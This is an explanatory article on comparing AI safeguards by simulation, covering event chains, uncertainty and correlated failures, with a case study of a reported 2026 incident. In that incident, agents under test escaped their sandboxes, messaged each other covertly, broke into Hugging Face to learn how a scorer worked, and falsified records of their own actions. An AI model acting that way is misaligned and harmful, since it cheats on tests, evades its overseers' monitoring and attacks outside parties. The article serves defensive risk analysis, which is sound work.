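# Comparing safeguards for AI systems by simulation before they are put in place

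## What a simulated comparison of safeguards is

A simulated comparison of safeguards is a calculation, usually done by computer, of how much harm an AI system would cause under each of several safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to lower the harm from an AI deployment. The comparison is meant to help the system's operator choose among the safeguards before putting any of them in place. The method was used in other fields before it was applied to AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed its first risk models of power plants in the 1970s, according to its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, and epidemiologists compare vaccination programmes in much the same way.

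Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a language model that works through tasks on its own with access to files, code and other software. The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and the company worries that it will get out and break into other people's computers. The company can afford one improvement. It can tighten the sandbox's network isolation, so that there are fewer ways out, or buy better monitoring, so that staff learn sooner when the agent has got out. It can't reasonably test each option on the public for a year and count the break-ins, because the victims would be people who never agreed to the experiment. If break-ins are rare, a year might also produce too few to tell the two options apart.

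Hospitals face the same difficulty with tuberculosis. Porgo, Norris and colleagues (2019) explain in *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development* that randomised trials of ways to stop it spreading on the wards are ethically and logistically impossible, so a World Health Organization guideline group took modelling studies into account. One study of a South African community estimated that mechanical ventilation would cut cases of extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis by 12% compared with natural ventilation. It also estimated that masks for health workers would prevent only 2% of all tuberculosis cases, but nearly two-thirds of the extensively drug-resistant cases among hospital staff. The masks' apparent value therefore depends on whose illness is counted, and anyone comparing safeguards has to decide that before running a simulation. The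 evidence favoured both measures but was weak and indirect.

### Before and after a named event

Safety engineers sort safeguards by when they act, using a diagram called a bow-tie. *Introduction to BowTie*, from the CAA, the British aviation regulator, puts a "top event" in the middle, the moment when people lose control of something hazardous. The threats that could cause it go on the left with the preventive controls, and the consequences that could follow go on the right with the recovery controls. The CAA's *Creating BowTies* describes the top event as bad but still recoverable, which is why the diagram includes the right side.

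An upstream control is a safeguard that acts before a named harmful event, to prevent it. A downstream mitigation acts after the event, to detect it, stop it or limit the damage. Suppose the company names the event "the agent connects to a machine outside the sandbox". Isolation is then an upstream control, and monitoring that detects and cuts the connection is a downstream mitigation.

Both labels depend on which event is chosen. If the company had chosen "the agent damages somebody's data", monitoring that cuts the connection in time would count as upstream too. *ReSonAte* (2021), a framework for judging the risk of autonomous systems while they run, makes use of this by describing bow-ties joined end to end, where a consequence in one becomes the top event of the next. The labels become confusing when the event is named carelessly. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support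 of Standards* (2024) gives the example of an AI model providing information on how to make a bioweapon, with filtered training data as a preventive barrier and the censoring of model outputs as a reactive one. But a filter that blocks the text before the user sees it has arguably prevented that event. The filter is reactive only if the event is the model writing the text.

"Upstream" and "downstream" are also used in another sense. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for work on a general-purpose model's capabilities and the controls its developer can add, and "downstream" for safety in a particular context of use. Its example is a humanoid robot, which in a care home needs limits on its force and in a factory needs a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. In this sense, an emergency stop that the model's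 developer builds in could be upstream even though it acts after things have gone wrong.

A bow-tie diagram takes little effort to draw, which is much of its appeal. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), interviewers had developers of AI agents fill one in, starting from a risk they had tried to reduce. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), an early proposal to bring the technique to AI developers, warns that it can easily over-simplify and often makes existing knowledge explicit without adding to it. The diagram also needs numbers before the company can use it to decide which improvement to buy.

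### Multiplying along a chain

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a bow-tie as a combination of two older diagrams. The left half is a fault tree. An analyst starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND where all must occur and with OR where any one is enough. The right half is an event tree, which runs forwards from an initiating event and branches each time a protective system works or fails. Neither half contains probabilities until somebody adds them. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) calls the diagram without them a static, qualitative model.

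The company's problem fits a very short event tree. For each task it gives the agent, suppose that:

1. the agent gets out of the sandbox with probability 0.10;
2. having got out, it finds a password that works on an outside machine with probability 0.50;
3. having got in, it does damage before anyone stops it with probability 0.60.

These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and are far too high for any sensible deployment. Harm occurs only if all three steps succeed, which makes this an event chain. Its probability is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 30 harmful tasks per thousand. Each figure must be the probability of that step *given* that the earlier steps succeeded. For example, agents that can escape a sandbox are probably better than average at finding passwords, so measuring the second figure on ordinary agents could make it too low.

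The third figure comes from a small fault tree. Staff fail to stop the agent if the monitor misses it (probability 0.50) or if the alarm sounds but they respond too late (probability 0.20 once the alarm has sounded). They stop it only if the monitor catches it and they respond in time, so the chance of failure is 1 − 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.60.

If each improvement halves the weakness it addresses, tighter isolation reduces harm more than better monitoring does. Tighter isolation lowers the probability of the first step from 0.10 to 0.05, and harm falls to 15 tasks per thousand. Better monitoring lowers the monitor's miss rate from 0.50 to 0.25, but the probability of the third step falls only to 1 − 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.40, because the slow responders are as slow as before, and harm falls to 20 tasks per thousand. A company that compared the two products by their advertised effect, a halving in each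 case, would have judged them equal.

Monte Carlo simulation reaches the same answers by running a model many times with randomly drawn inputs and counting the outcomes. For every simulated task, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, treats the step as having succeeded if the number falls below the step's probability, and records a harm if all three steps succeed. This is unnecessary for three fixed probabilities, which can simply be multiplied. It becomes useful when the tree has hundreds of branches, or when the analyst does not know the probabilities and wants to enter a range for each. Touzet and colleagues recommend it for AI for the second reason, because there is so little historical data with which to set the probabilities.

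### What more runs can and cannot fix

Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes only from running a simulation a limited number of times. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard formula for it. The standard error of an average is σ/√n, where σ is the spread of the individual results and n is the number of runs, so quadrupling the runs halves the error. Suppose the company's analyst simulates 1,000 tasks under each option to detect a gap of 5 harmful tasks per thousand. The standard error of the estimated gap is nearly 6 per thousand, so the simulation will fail to put isolation ahead roughly one time in five. With 100,000 tasks under each option, the standard error falls to about 0.6 per thousand, and sampling error is very unlikely to change the order.

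The result of a simulated comparison is safe only as a statement about the model. Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) simulated a longer chain for the same choice in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, and they state that their confidence intervals describe Monte Carlo uncertainty, not whether the model is correct.

Parameter uncertainty means that the analyst doesn't know the right numbers to put into a model. If the analyst believes the chance of escape could be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.18, the chain gives anywhere from 6 to 54 harmful tasks per thousand when no improvements are made. A million more runs would trace that range more smoothly but would not narrow it. The analyst can narrow it with evidence, for instance by having skilled testers attack the sandbox for a few weeks.

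Drawing such inputs at random can mislead if it ignores what nuclear analysts call the state-of-knowledge correlation, which arises when two inputs depend on the same unknown. Suppose two copies of the same filter guard one route, and the analyst thinks this make of filter misses either 10% or 30% of attempts, with even odds. Both copies have the same rate, so they both miss the same attempt either 1% or 9% of the time, which averages 5%. A program that draws the two rates separately will average 20% × 20% = 4%, which makes the pair look better than it is. Drouin and colleagues warn that ignoring the correlation understates both the average risk and the uncertainty around it.

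Structural uncertainty is not knowing whether the model has the right parts and connections. Drouin and colleagues divide it into model uncertainty and completeness uncertainty. Model uncertainty arises when there are several ways to model part of a reactor and no agreement on which is right. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the model leaves out, whether or not the analysts know of the omission. In the company's chain, the agent might have a way out that the model omits. The chain might also lack a common-cause failure, a single fault or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once, such as a stolen administrator account that opens the network and silences the alarm.

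More data on the existing steps will not fix this. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a linear model of a nonlinear system, which stays wrong however much data an analyst adds. An analyst can instead build the model in a second way and see whether the answer changes, as Porgo and colleagues describe. This tests only the alternatives somebody has thought of. For omissions nobody knows about, the nuclear guidance relies on other means, such as safety margins.

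In practice, modelers give less attention to a model's structure than to its numbers, probably because varying a number takes a minute and rebuilding a model takes weeks. This happens even in health economics, where guidelines call for examining both. *Simple but not simpler*, a systematic review of models of cervical cancer screening, found that about half the studies did not account for structural uncertainty.

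### Validation

If the company's code returns 0.03 for the chain above, it does what its author intended. Modellers call this check verification, or internal validation. A program can pass it and still fail to describe real agents or sandboxes. "Validation" on its own means checking a model's output against what happens in the real system.

Porgo and colleagues list several weaker checks that are also called validation. Experts may judge the model plausible. Another model may give the same result, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the two were built independently, since both can omit the same escape route. Two forms of validation are more demanding. In external validation, the model reproduces real outcomes that its builders did not use to make it. In predictive validation, it forecasts events that then occur. The South African tuberculosis model passed an external validation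 test against survey data on how common the disease and its resistant forms were. A similar test of the sandbox model would require a count of real break-ins, which the company hopes to avoid.

### Ranking options and predicting harm

The company needs to know which purchase would leave fewer break-ins, but does not strictly need to know how many to expect. Comparing the options can be easier than predicting the number, because an error that affects every option equally does not change their ranking. However, an error that favours one option can make the comparison wrong without any warning.

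Both cases fit the same chain. In the first, the analyst put the probability of the second step, an escaped agent finding a working password, at 0.50 when it is 0.10. In the second, the three original figures are right but the model omits a route. In a further 50 tasks per thousand, the agent enters an outside machine through a service it has permission to use, with a password the company supplied. Isolation has no effect on this route, while monitoring works as well on it as on the original one.

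| Harmful tasks per thousand | Model as built | Truth, if the password step is 0.10 | Truth, if there is a second route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter isolation | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| Better monitoring | 20 | 4 | 40 |

If the model's password step is wrong, every forecast is five times too high, but isolation is still the better buy by the same ratio. If the model leaves out the route, the forecasts are off by a smaller factor, but the company buys the wrong safeguard. The size of a model's error is therefore a poor guide to whether its ranking of safeguards will hold. That depends on whether the error affects every option equally, and checking this requires looking at what each safeguard acts on.

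Even the error that leaves the ranking unchanged distorts the estimate of how much isolation helps. In the model as built, isolation prevents 15 harmful tasks per thousand compared with making no improvement, but the true figure in the first case is 3. If the company also wants to know whether isolation is worth its price, it will overestimate the benefit by a factor of five.

Researchers who study driving simulators call the two standards absolute and relative validity. A simulator has absolute validity if drivers' measurements in it match those on the road. It has relative validity, as *Beyond Basics* explains, if the measurements differ but a factor such as alcohol changes them in the same way in both places. Relative validity is less demanding, but it is easy to accept on weak evidence. *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* reports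 how long drivers took to react when the car ahead changed speed. Without the drug, they took 2.75 seconds on the road and 2.29 in the simulator, so the simulator did not have absolute validity on this measure. The drug's effect did not differ significantly between the two settings, which supports relative validity. But only about a dozen drivers contributed to that comparison, a sample that could easily miss a real difference, and at the lower dose their delay grew by 0.95 seconds on the road and only 0.12 in the simulator. *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance*, a study of older and younger drivers, sets a stricter test: the groups should differ in the simulator where they differ on the road, and only there.

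Rankings also have a statistical advantage, because noisy simulations reveal the correct order of the options much sooner than they give precise estimates. *Ordinal Optimization* (2013), an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science*, describes this convergence as exponentially fast. Analysts can get a ranking even sooner by testing every option on the same random draws, so that isolation and monitoring face the same simulated tasks and neither gets easier ones by chance. In the company's chain, this cuts the variance of the estimated gap between the two by more than half. *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* notes that the technique works well across a broad range of models, though mathematicians can prove that it helps for only some of them.

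This speed applies only to sampling error. A simulation that omits the second route will quickly favor isolation, and more runs will not change that. When two defensible models rank the safeguards differently, the company needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which more computing will not provide. The seriousness of this problem depends on the kind of simulation. Kinds now used for AI include event chains with assumed probabilities; models of misuse; risk models filled in by expert elicitation (a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates, with ranges, from experts); simulations of reviewers, users and the public; and deployment replay, in which developers feed past real conversations to a new model and measure its responses.

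## A simulated chain of events: isolation against monitoring

In the company's three-step chain, tighter isolation ranked above better monitoring. Ozer and colleagues compared much the same options in a five-step chain and found the opposite. They simulated 100,000 runs under each set of controls. With weak controls throughout, 2.5% of runs ended in an incident that affected an outside organisation. Strong network isolation lowered that to 1.9%, and strong monitoring lowered it to 1.1%.

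Those figures follow from five equations, not from measurements of a real sandbox or monitor. The equations are short enough to work through by hand, and they give monitoring a built-in advantage. As in the company's case, isolation acts before the agent escapes and monitoring acts after.

### The July 2026 incident

Ozer and colleagues built their simulation in response to a real break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model carried out most of the activity. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the tests to find out what the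 models could do at full strength.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

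The agents were trying to cheat on the test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 of their actions, in which the company treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the solutions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seem to be connected with the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. Many were working on tasks that may have no solution. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other.

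OpenAI's monitoring failed along with its isolation. According to *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face's own AI-assisted alerts uncovered the intrusion, which the company announced on 16 July. OpenAI's security tools raised an alert three days later, and its staff did not connect the two until 20 July. They had missed an earlier chance, described in OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

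OpenAI also has monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system it has since deployed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring methods. Someone choosing between isolation and monitoring could therefore draw either conclusion from these events, since the sandbox OpenAI had tested failed and the monitor that might have helped was not running.

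### The five stages

Ozer and colleagues divide an incident of this kind into five stages and count a run as an incident only if all five occur. Seven inputs, each between 0 and 1, set the probabilities. Three describe the agent and its task: capability (C), reward pressure (R) and task difficulty (D). The other four measure how weak the controls are: isolation (I), credentials (K), monitoring (M) and authorization (A), which includes human approval of risky actions. A weakness of 0 represents the strongest control the model allows.

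| Stage | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better result | −3.0 + 1.7C + 1.3R + 1.1D |
| Containment escape | It reaches something outside its assigned environment | −2.2 + 2.1C + 1.4I |
| Usable access | It gets credentials, or the power to run code | −2.5 + 1.7C + 1.8K |
| Persistence | It keeps its access long enough to continue | −2.4 + 1.4C + 1.1M |
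| Detection failure | Monitoring and authorization fail to catch it before it has an outside effect | −1.4 + 2.3M + 1.2A |

The scores are log-odds, which can take any value, and the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns a score x into a probability. Scores of −2, 0 and 2 give probabilities of 12%, 50% and 88%. The constant at the start of each line sets the probability when every input is zero, and each coefficient sets how far its input can move the score.

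For each run, the computer draws the inputs from Beta distributions, which range from 0 to 1. Beta(a, b) has an average of a/(a + b), so capability, drawn from Beta(5,3), averages 0.625. Reward pressure and task difficulty come from Beta(4,3) and average 0.571. The strength of a weak control comes from Beta(2,5), so its weakness, which is 1 minus its strength, averages 0.714. In the isolation-only and monitoring-only configurations, the strength of the one strong control comes from Beta(7,2), so its weakness averages 0.222. In the layered configuration, the strengths of all four controls come from Beta(8,2), so their weakness averages 0.2.

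### The same answer by hand

Putting the average of every input into the equations reproduces most of the result. Under weak controls, for example, the score for containment escape is −2.2 + 2.1 × 0.625 + 1.4 × 0.714 = 0.11, which gives a probability of 0.53. Strong isolation reduces the last term to 1.4 × 0.222, which lowers the score to −0.58 and the probability to 0.36. The remaining stages work the same way.

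| | Weak controls | Isolation only | Monitoring only | Layered controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.362 | 0.362 | 0.362 | 0.362 |
| Containment escape | 0.528 | 0.360 | 0.528 | 0.353 |
| Usable access | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.254 |
| Persistence | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| Detection failure | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 0.332 |
| **All five, by hand** | 2.14% | 1.46% | 0.95% | 0.23% |
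| **All five, simulated** | 2.498% | 1.868% | 1.093% | 0.301% |

The simulated rates are a little higher than the hand-calculated ones, mainly because capability appears in four of the five equations. In runs with a very capable agent, four probabilities rise together, and these runs raise the average by more than runs with weak agents lower it. Isolation also looks slightly less effective in the simulation than in the hand calculation, because capable agents cause a disproportionate share of the incidents and isolation works less well against them. For an agent of maximum capability, strong isolation leaves 78% of the weak-control risk, compared with 68% for an average agent.

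Sampling error is not a serious concern here. The 95% interval runs from 1.78% to 1.95% for isolation alone and from 1.03% to 1.16% for monitoring alone.

### Why monitoring comes out ahead

Isolation appears in one equation and monitoring in two. Strong isolation lowers only the chance of escape, which leaves 68% of the weak-control risk at average inputs. Strong monitoring cuts persistence to 67% of its former value and detection failure to 66%, which multiply to leave 44% of the risk.

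Improving isolation further would not close the gap with monitoring. With isolation weakness at zero, the score for escape is −2.2 + 2.1 × 0.625 = −0.89, which gives the average agent a 29% chance of escaping. Perfect isolation leaves 55% of the risk present under weak controls, while strong monitoring leaves 44%. To match strong monitoring, isolation would have to lower the average agent's chance of escape to about 23%, but 29% is the lowest it can reach. Even an agent with zero capability would escape perfect isolation 10% of the time.

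It is reasonable to assume that no sandbox is perfect. After the July incident, OpenAI reduced its models' connections to the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. It then set AI agents to attack what was left. They found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service, according to OpenAI's account quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) warns against relying on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. But neither source supports 29% or any other particular figure, and the ranking of the two safeguards depends on that figure.

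The rest of monitoring's lead comes from the persistence equation, which doesn't match the paper's own table of stages. The table gives the main control on persistence as "ephemeral infrastructure and rapid revocation". Ephemeral infrastructure means machines that the operator discards after each run, which sounds closer to isolation than to monitoring. Yet the only term for the controls in the equation is monitoring weakness. Changing that term, while leaving every number as published, reverses the result at average inputs.

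| Control that persistence depends on | Isolation only | Monitoring only |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, as published | 1.46% | 0.95% |
| Some other control, weak in both cases | 1.46% | 1.41% |
| Isolation | 0.98% | 1.41% |

The incident doesn't show which version is right. When OpenAI rebuilt a compromised service in early July, it unintentionally wiped out the agents' message board, so replacing infrastructure can interrupt them. But the agents had set up another board by 8 July.

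The published version may also count the same alarm twice. Monitoring can shorten an agent's stay only if somebody acts on the monitor's reports, yet the model treats detection at the last stage as independent of the monitor's earlier failure to catch the agent. An agent that reaches the last stage is probably hard for this monitor to detect, so its chance of evading detection there should be higher than in the equation.

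The detection equation also omits capability, so in the simulation the most capable agent is as easy to catch as the least capable. In July, agents put a good deal of work into falsifying the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which Ozer and colleagues misreport as the share of attempts that succeeded. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read.

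The model also counts noticing an agent as stopping it. The staff who looked into the alarm of 27 June had noticed the agents and let them carry on. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI detected a later escape, on 20 September, within minutes, but that the training run went on for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the claim. The company's three-step chain had a separate figure for slow responders, which was one reason better monitoring did worse there. Leaving that figure out of this model favours monitoring, because slow responders make an alarm less useful but don't affect how well a sandbox holds.

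### Safeguards the simulation left out

Ozer and colleagues simulated only two single improvements, but their equations can describe others. The figures below come from the same hand calculation at average inputs, with one change at a time.

| Single improvement | Share of weak-control risk that remains |
|---|---|
| Strong monitoring | 44% |
| Strong credential controls | 57% |
| Reward pressure and task difficulty both halved | 61% |
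| Strong isolation | 68% |
| Strong authorization | 83% |

Isolation ranks fourth out of five under these equations. Strong credential controls, meaning passwords and keys that expire quickly and give access only to what the task requires, would do better. They might be less effective in practice than in the table, because agents got into Hugging Face with credentials that belonged to its users and were already exposed on the public internet, so OpenAI could not have made them expire.

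Halving reward pressure and task difficulty corresponds roughly to redesigning the test, another upstream control. Ozer and colleagues call this kind of measure the main control on reward hacking, but none of their four configurations includes it, and the chance of reward hacking is 36% in all of them. This seems a serious omission in light of the July incident, where much of the agents' discussion concerned tasks that no model had ever solved.

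Instructions may matter even more. In a follow-up test, OpenAI gave its models the standing instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT, and found that their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. The published equations can't produce a fall that large at the first stage, because even with no reward pressure and the easiest possible tasks, the average agent would still reward hack 13% of the time. A company that relied on this model would therefore not learn that instructions, the cheapest option on its list, might also be the best.

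### A robustness test that could hardly fail

Ozer and colleagues checked whether their findings depended on the coefficients they had chosen. In each of 300 draws, they multiplied every constant and coefficient by its own random factor between 0.75 and 1.25, then simulated all four configurations again with 10,000 runs each. Layered controls had the lowest incident rate and weak controls had the highest in all 300 draws. The researchers conclude that this ordering is not an artefact of their coefficients.

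The layered configuration would have ranked safest and the weak one riskiest whatever random factors the computer picked to scale the coefficients. The layered configuration draws all four of its control strengths from a higher distribution than any alternative does, and the weak configuration is never stronger than an alternative on any control. The factors are positive, so they cannot change a coefficient's sign, and a weaker control always means more risk. Only sampling error could have changed these rankings, and it was unlikely to. At the published rates, 10,000 runs would give about 250 incidents under weak controls and 187 with isolation alone, a gap of three standard errors.

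In practice, a safeguard against misuse can hinder efforts to limit the damage from an attack, and no setting of these equations allows for that. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Its staff had to switch to a model they could run themselves.

Strong isolation could have left less risk than strong monitoring in some of the test's 300 draws, but the paper doesn't report how often it did. If every relevant number takes the value within the 25% range that most favours isolation, strong isolation leaves 54% of the weak-control risk at average inputs and strong monitoring leaves 61%. This result needs nine separate numbers to favour isolation at once, so monitoring probably left less risk in nearly all of the draws.

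Even so, such a result would be weak evidence in favour of monitoring. A range of 25% is narrow for numbers chosen by judgment. At the end of the range most favourable to isolation, a perfect sandbox still lets the average agent out about 15% of the time, so the test never includes a sandbox that reliably holds. It also does not vary the Beta distributions or the choice of which control belongs in which equation. Varying the coefficients addresses parameter uncertainty, but the form of the persistence equation is a structural uncertainty, and changing one term there had an effect that 300 draws probably could not produce.

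The test is more informative about how much layered controls help. They cut the incident rate by 74% to 98% compared with weak controls, with a median of 87%. Part of that spread is sampling error, since a typical draw would have only about 30 incidents under layered controls.

Few people would dispute that four strong controls are better than one, and OpenAI recommends multiple, overlapping and independent controls based on the incident alone. An operator who can afford only one improvement needs to know which one helps most, but the model's ranking of single improvements is the result that depends most on its authors' choices. The model also leaves out prices, so it can't compare one excellent control with two adequate ones at the same cost.

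### How far the numbers can be trusted

Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that all their parameters are judgments, not fitted to data from OpenAI, Hugging Face or anyone else, and they ask readers to treat the percentages as meaningful only within the model. They say the rates cannot be validated because nobody knows how often incidents of this kind happen in the real world. They also acknowledge that a single misconfiguration could weaken isolation, credentials and monitoring together, a common-cause failure that the model doesn't represent because its stages are largely independent.

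Ozer and colleagues do compare their simulation with one experiment. Denison and colleagues built a series of tasks that gave a language model growing opportunities to tamper with its own reward, and it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (0.137%). The simulated rate under weak controls is 18 times higher, even though the simulation is meant to represent ordinary conditions and the experiment was designed to invite tampering. Ozer and colleagues expected no close agreement, and argue only that their range is not wrong by orders of magnitude. But if a factor of 18 is acceptable, the comparison can't help anyone choose between two safeguards whose simulated rates differ by a factor of 1.7.

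Another table, which the paper describes as a robustness check, breaks down the weak-control runs by capability and monitoring weakness. The incident rate generally rises with both, but since these are the same runs of the same equations, the pattern only reflects what is already in the equations. The rates in the row for the strongest monitoring are also erratic, at 1.9% for agents of middling capability, 3.4% for the next band up and zero for the most capable agents. The paper calls the bands quintiles, but the published rates average out to the overall 2.5% only if the bands are equal slices of the scale from 0 to 1. In that case the row contains about 160 of the 100,000 runs, and the three rates probably come from one, two and zero incidents.

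A further difficulty is that the rates are per run, while a real evaluation involves many agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If each run stands for one agent and the runs are independent, 1,000 agents under layered controls would still have about a 95% chance of causing at least one incident. The agents in July were not independent, because each could use what the others had discovered. An operator who wants to avoid any incident would need to model the whole group, and the safeguards might rank differently in that model. For example, a monitor that catches the first agent to escape could protect against all the later ones, or a single unnoticed escape could make the sandbox useless against every agent.

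The model is still useful because it shows that the case for monitoring depends on two testable claims: good monitoring acts at two separate stages, so it can catch agents at the second that it missed at the first, and strong isolation cannot lower an average agent's chance of escape from 53% to below about 23%. Ozer and colleagues propose calibrating individual stages with experiments on closed test networks and with anonymised incident data. A company could begin by letting its own agents attack the old sandbox and the improved one, and counting how often they escape each.

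The paper's sensitivity analysis would lead the company to collect data on other inputs before isolation. It ranks the seven inputs by how strongly each correlates with simulated incidents, and the paper recommends getting better data on the most influential ones. Capability ranks first, with a correlation of 0.088, monitoring weakness second, with 0.034, and isolation weakness sixth, with 0.013. Isolation ranks low partly because the equation gives it so little effect on escape, which is the assumption that most needs checking. The value of a measurement depends on whether it could change the decision, and a few weeks of attacks on a sandbox could reverse this one.

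## When safeguards fail together or opponents adapt

In that simulation, a fault in one control left the others at full strength, and the agent didn't change its behaviour in response to the safeguards it met. These two assumptions favoured layered controls, and the robustness test didn't vary either of them. Both are common in simulated comparisons, partly because they simplify the arithmetic.

### The product formula

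Suppose several safeguards stand between an attack and the harm it could do, and safeguard *i* misses the attack with probability mᵢ. If they fail independently, so that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by another, the probability that all *n* of them miss is

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be ten times safer than the ten combined.

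*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the formula to an insurer's AI assistant. It assumes that when a user tries to override the assistant's instructions, the model refuses 60% of the time, a filter on requests catches 70% and a filter on answers catches 50%, so 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 6%, get through. The same three layers let through 42% of hostile instructions that arrive in a document the assistant reads, mainly because the document doesn't pass through the request filter. They stop none of the requests for files that the user has no right to see, while a check on access rights stops 98%. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to protection, because a layer doesn't help against an attack it can't detect. The two filters also block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

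All of these rates are assumptions. Darapaneni and colleagues report that a Monte Carlo simulation came within 1.5 percentage points of the formula, but this only verifies the code, since the simulation uses the same rates and also assumes independence. They also describe three ways in which independence fails. The same input can defeat several layers built from one family of models. Several filters can miss attacks in the same language, such as Telugu written in Latin letters. And in a design that keeps untrusted documents away from the model that can act, an attack through the channel between the two parts can leave only one layer working.

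### How often real safeguards miss together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how far the formula holds for safeguards that check an agent's actions before they run. The test set contained 560 actions that should be blocked. The safeguards were four language models acting as judges and a list of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text.

| Pair of safeguards | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
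|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

For two safeguards that see the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula that replaces the simple product:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses, and when it is zero the formula reduces to the product of the two miss rates. The two judges' figures imply a ρ of about 0.43. The second judge is still worth having because it halves the number of misses, but an analyst who multiplied the rates would have expected it to cut misses to a tenth.

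The rules perform worse alone than either judge, but adding them to a judge helps more than adding another judge. Yang tried adding different safeguards to each of the four possible stacks of three judges. Across those stacks, the rules caught 86 actions that the judges had let through, while a fourth judge caught 22. If requests for human review count as catches rather than misses, the totals are 31 and 21. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate by 20% but caught nothing that the stacks had missed. A company that compared these products by their separate scores would have paid for extra rules that did not improve its stack on this test.

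Using judges from different developers doesn't solve the problem. Three of the four judges came from one developer and the fourth from another, and misses were correlated in all six pairs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. Some of the correlation arises because certain actions are hard for any judge to assess. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of it to this, depending on how difficulty is measured and how a miss is defined. If hard cases are the cause, a safeguard that uses different information should help more than another model reading the same text.

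The rules may not fail independently of the judges in other settings. On a separate set of cases about cloud systems and software infrastructure, which the rules were not written for, they missed 52.9% of the actions that should be blocked. When the rules were paired with a judge on these cases, the overlap in their misses was about midway between what independence would produce and complete overlap.

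### One fault that weakens every control

A common-cause failure can do more damage than correlated misses, because it can disable safeguards that have nothing else in common. Ozer and colleagues left it out of their simulation, but their published rates are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose that a single fault, such as a stolen administrator account, reduces layered controls to weak ones with probability c. The incident rate is then

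(1 − c) × 0.301% + c × 2.498%

| Probability of the fault (c) | Incident rate with layered controls | Share of incidents that occur with the fault present |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.41% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.52% | 48% |
| 20% | 0.74% | 67% |
| 36% | 1.09% | 82% |

A 10% chance of the fault also limits how far better controls can reduce the risk. Even if the four controls worked perfectly whenever the fault was absent, the incident rate would still be 0.25%. Halving the chance of the fault would lower the rate to 0.41%, while halving the incident rate when the fault is absent would lower the overall rate to 0.39%. Giving each control its own administrator account might therefore reduce incidents about as much as a large improvement to all four controls, probably at a lower cost.

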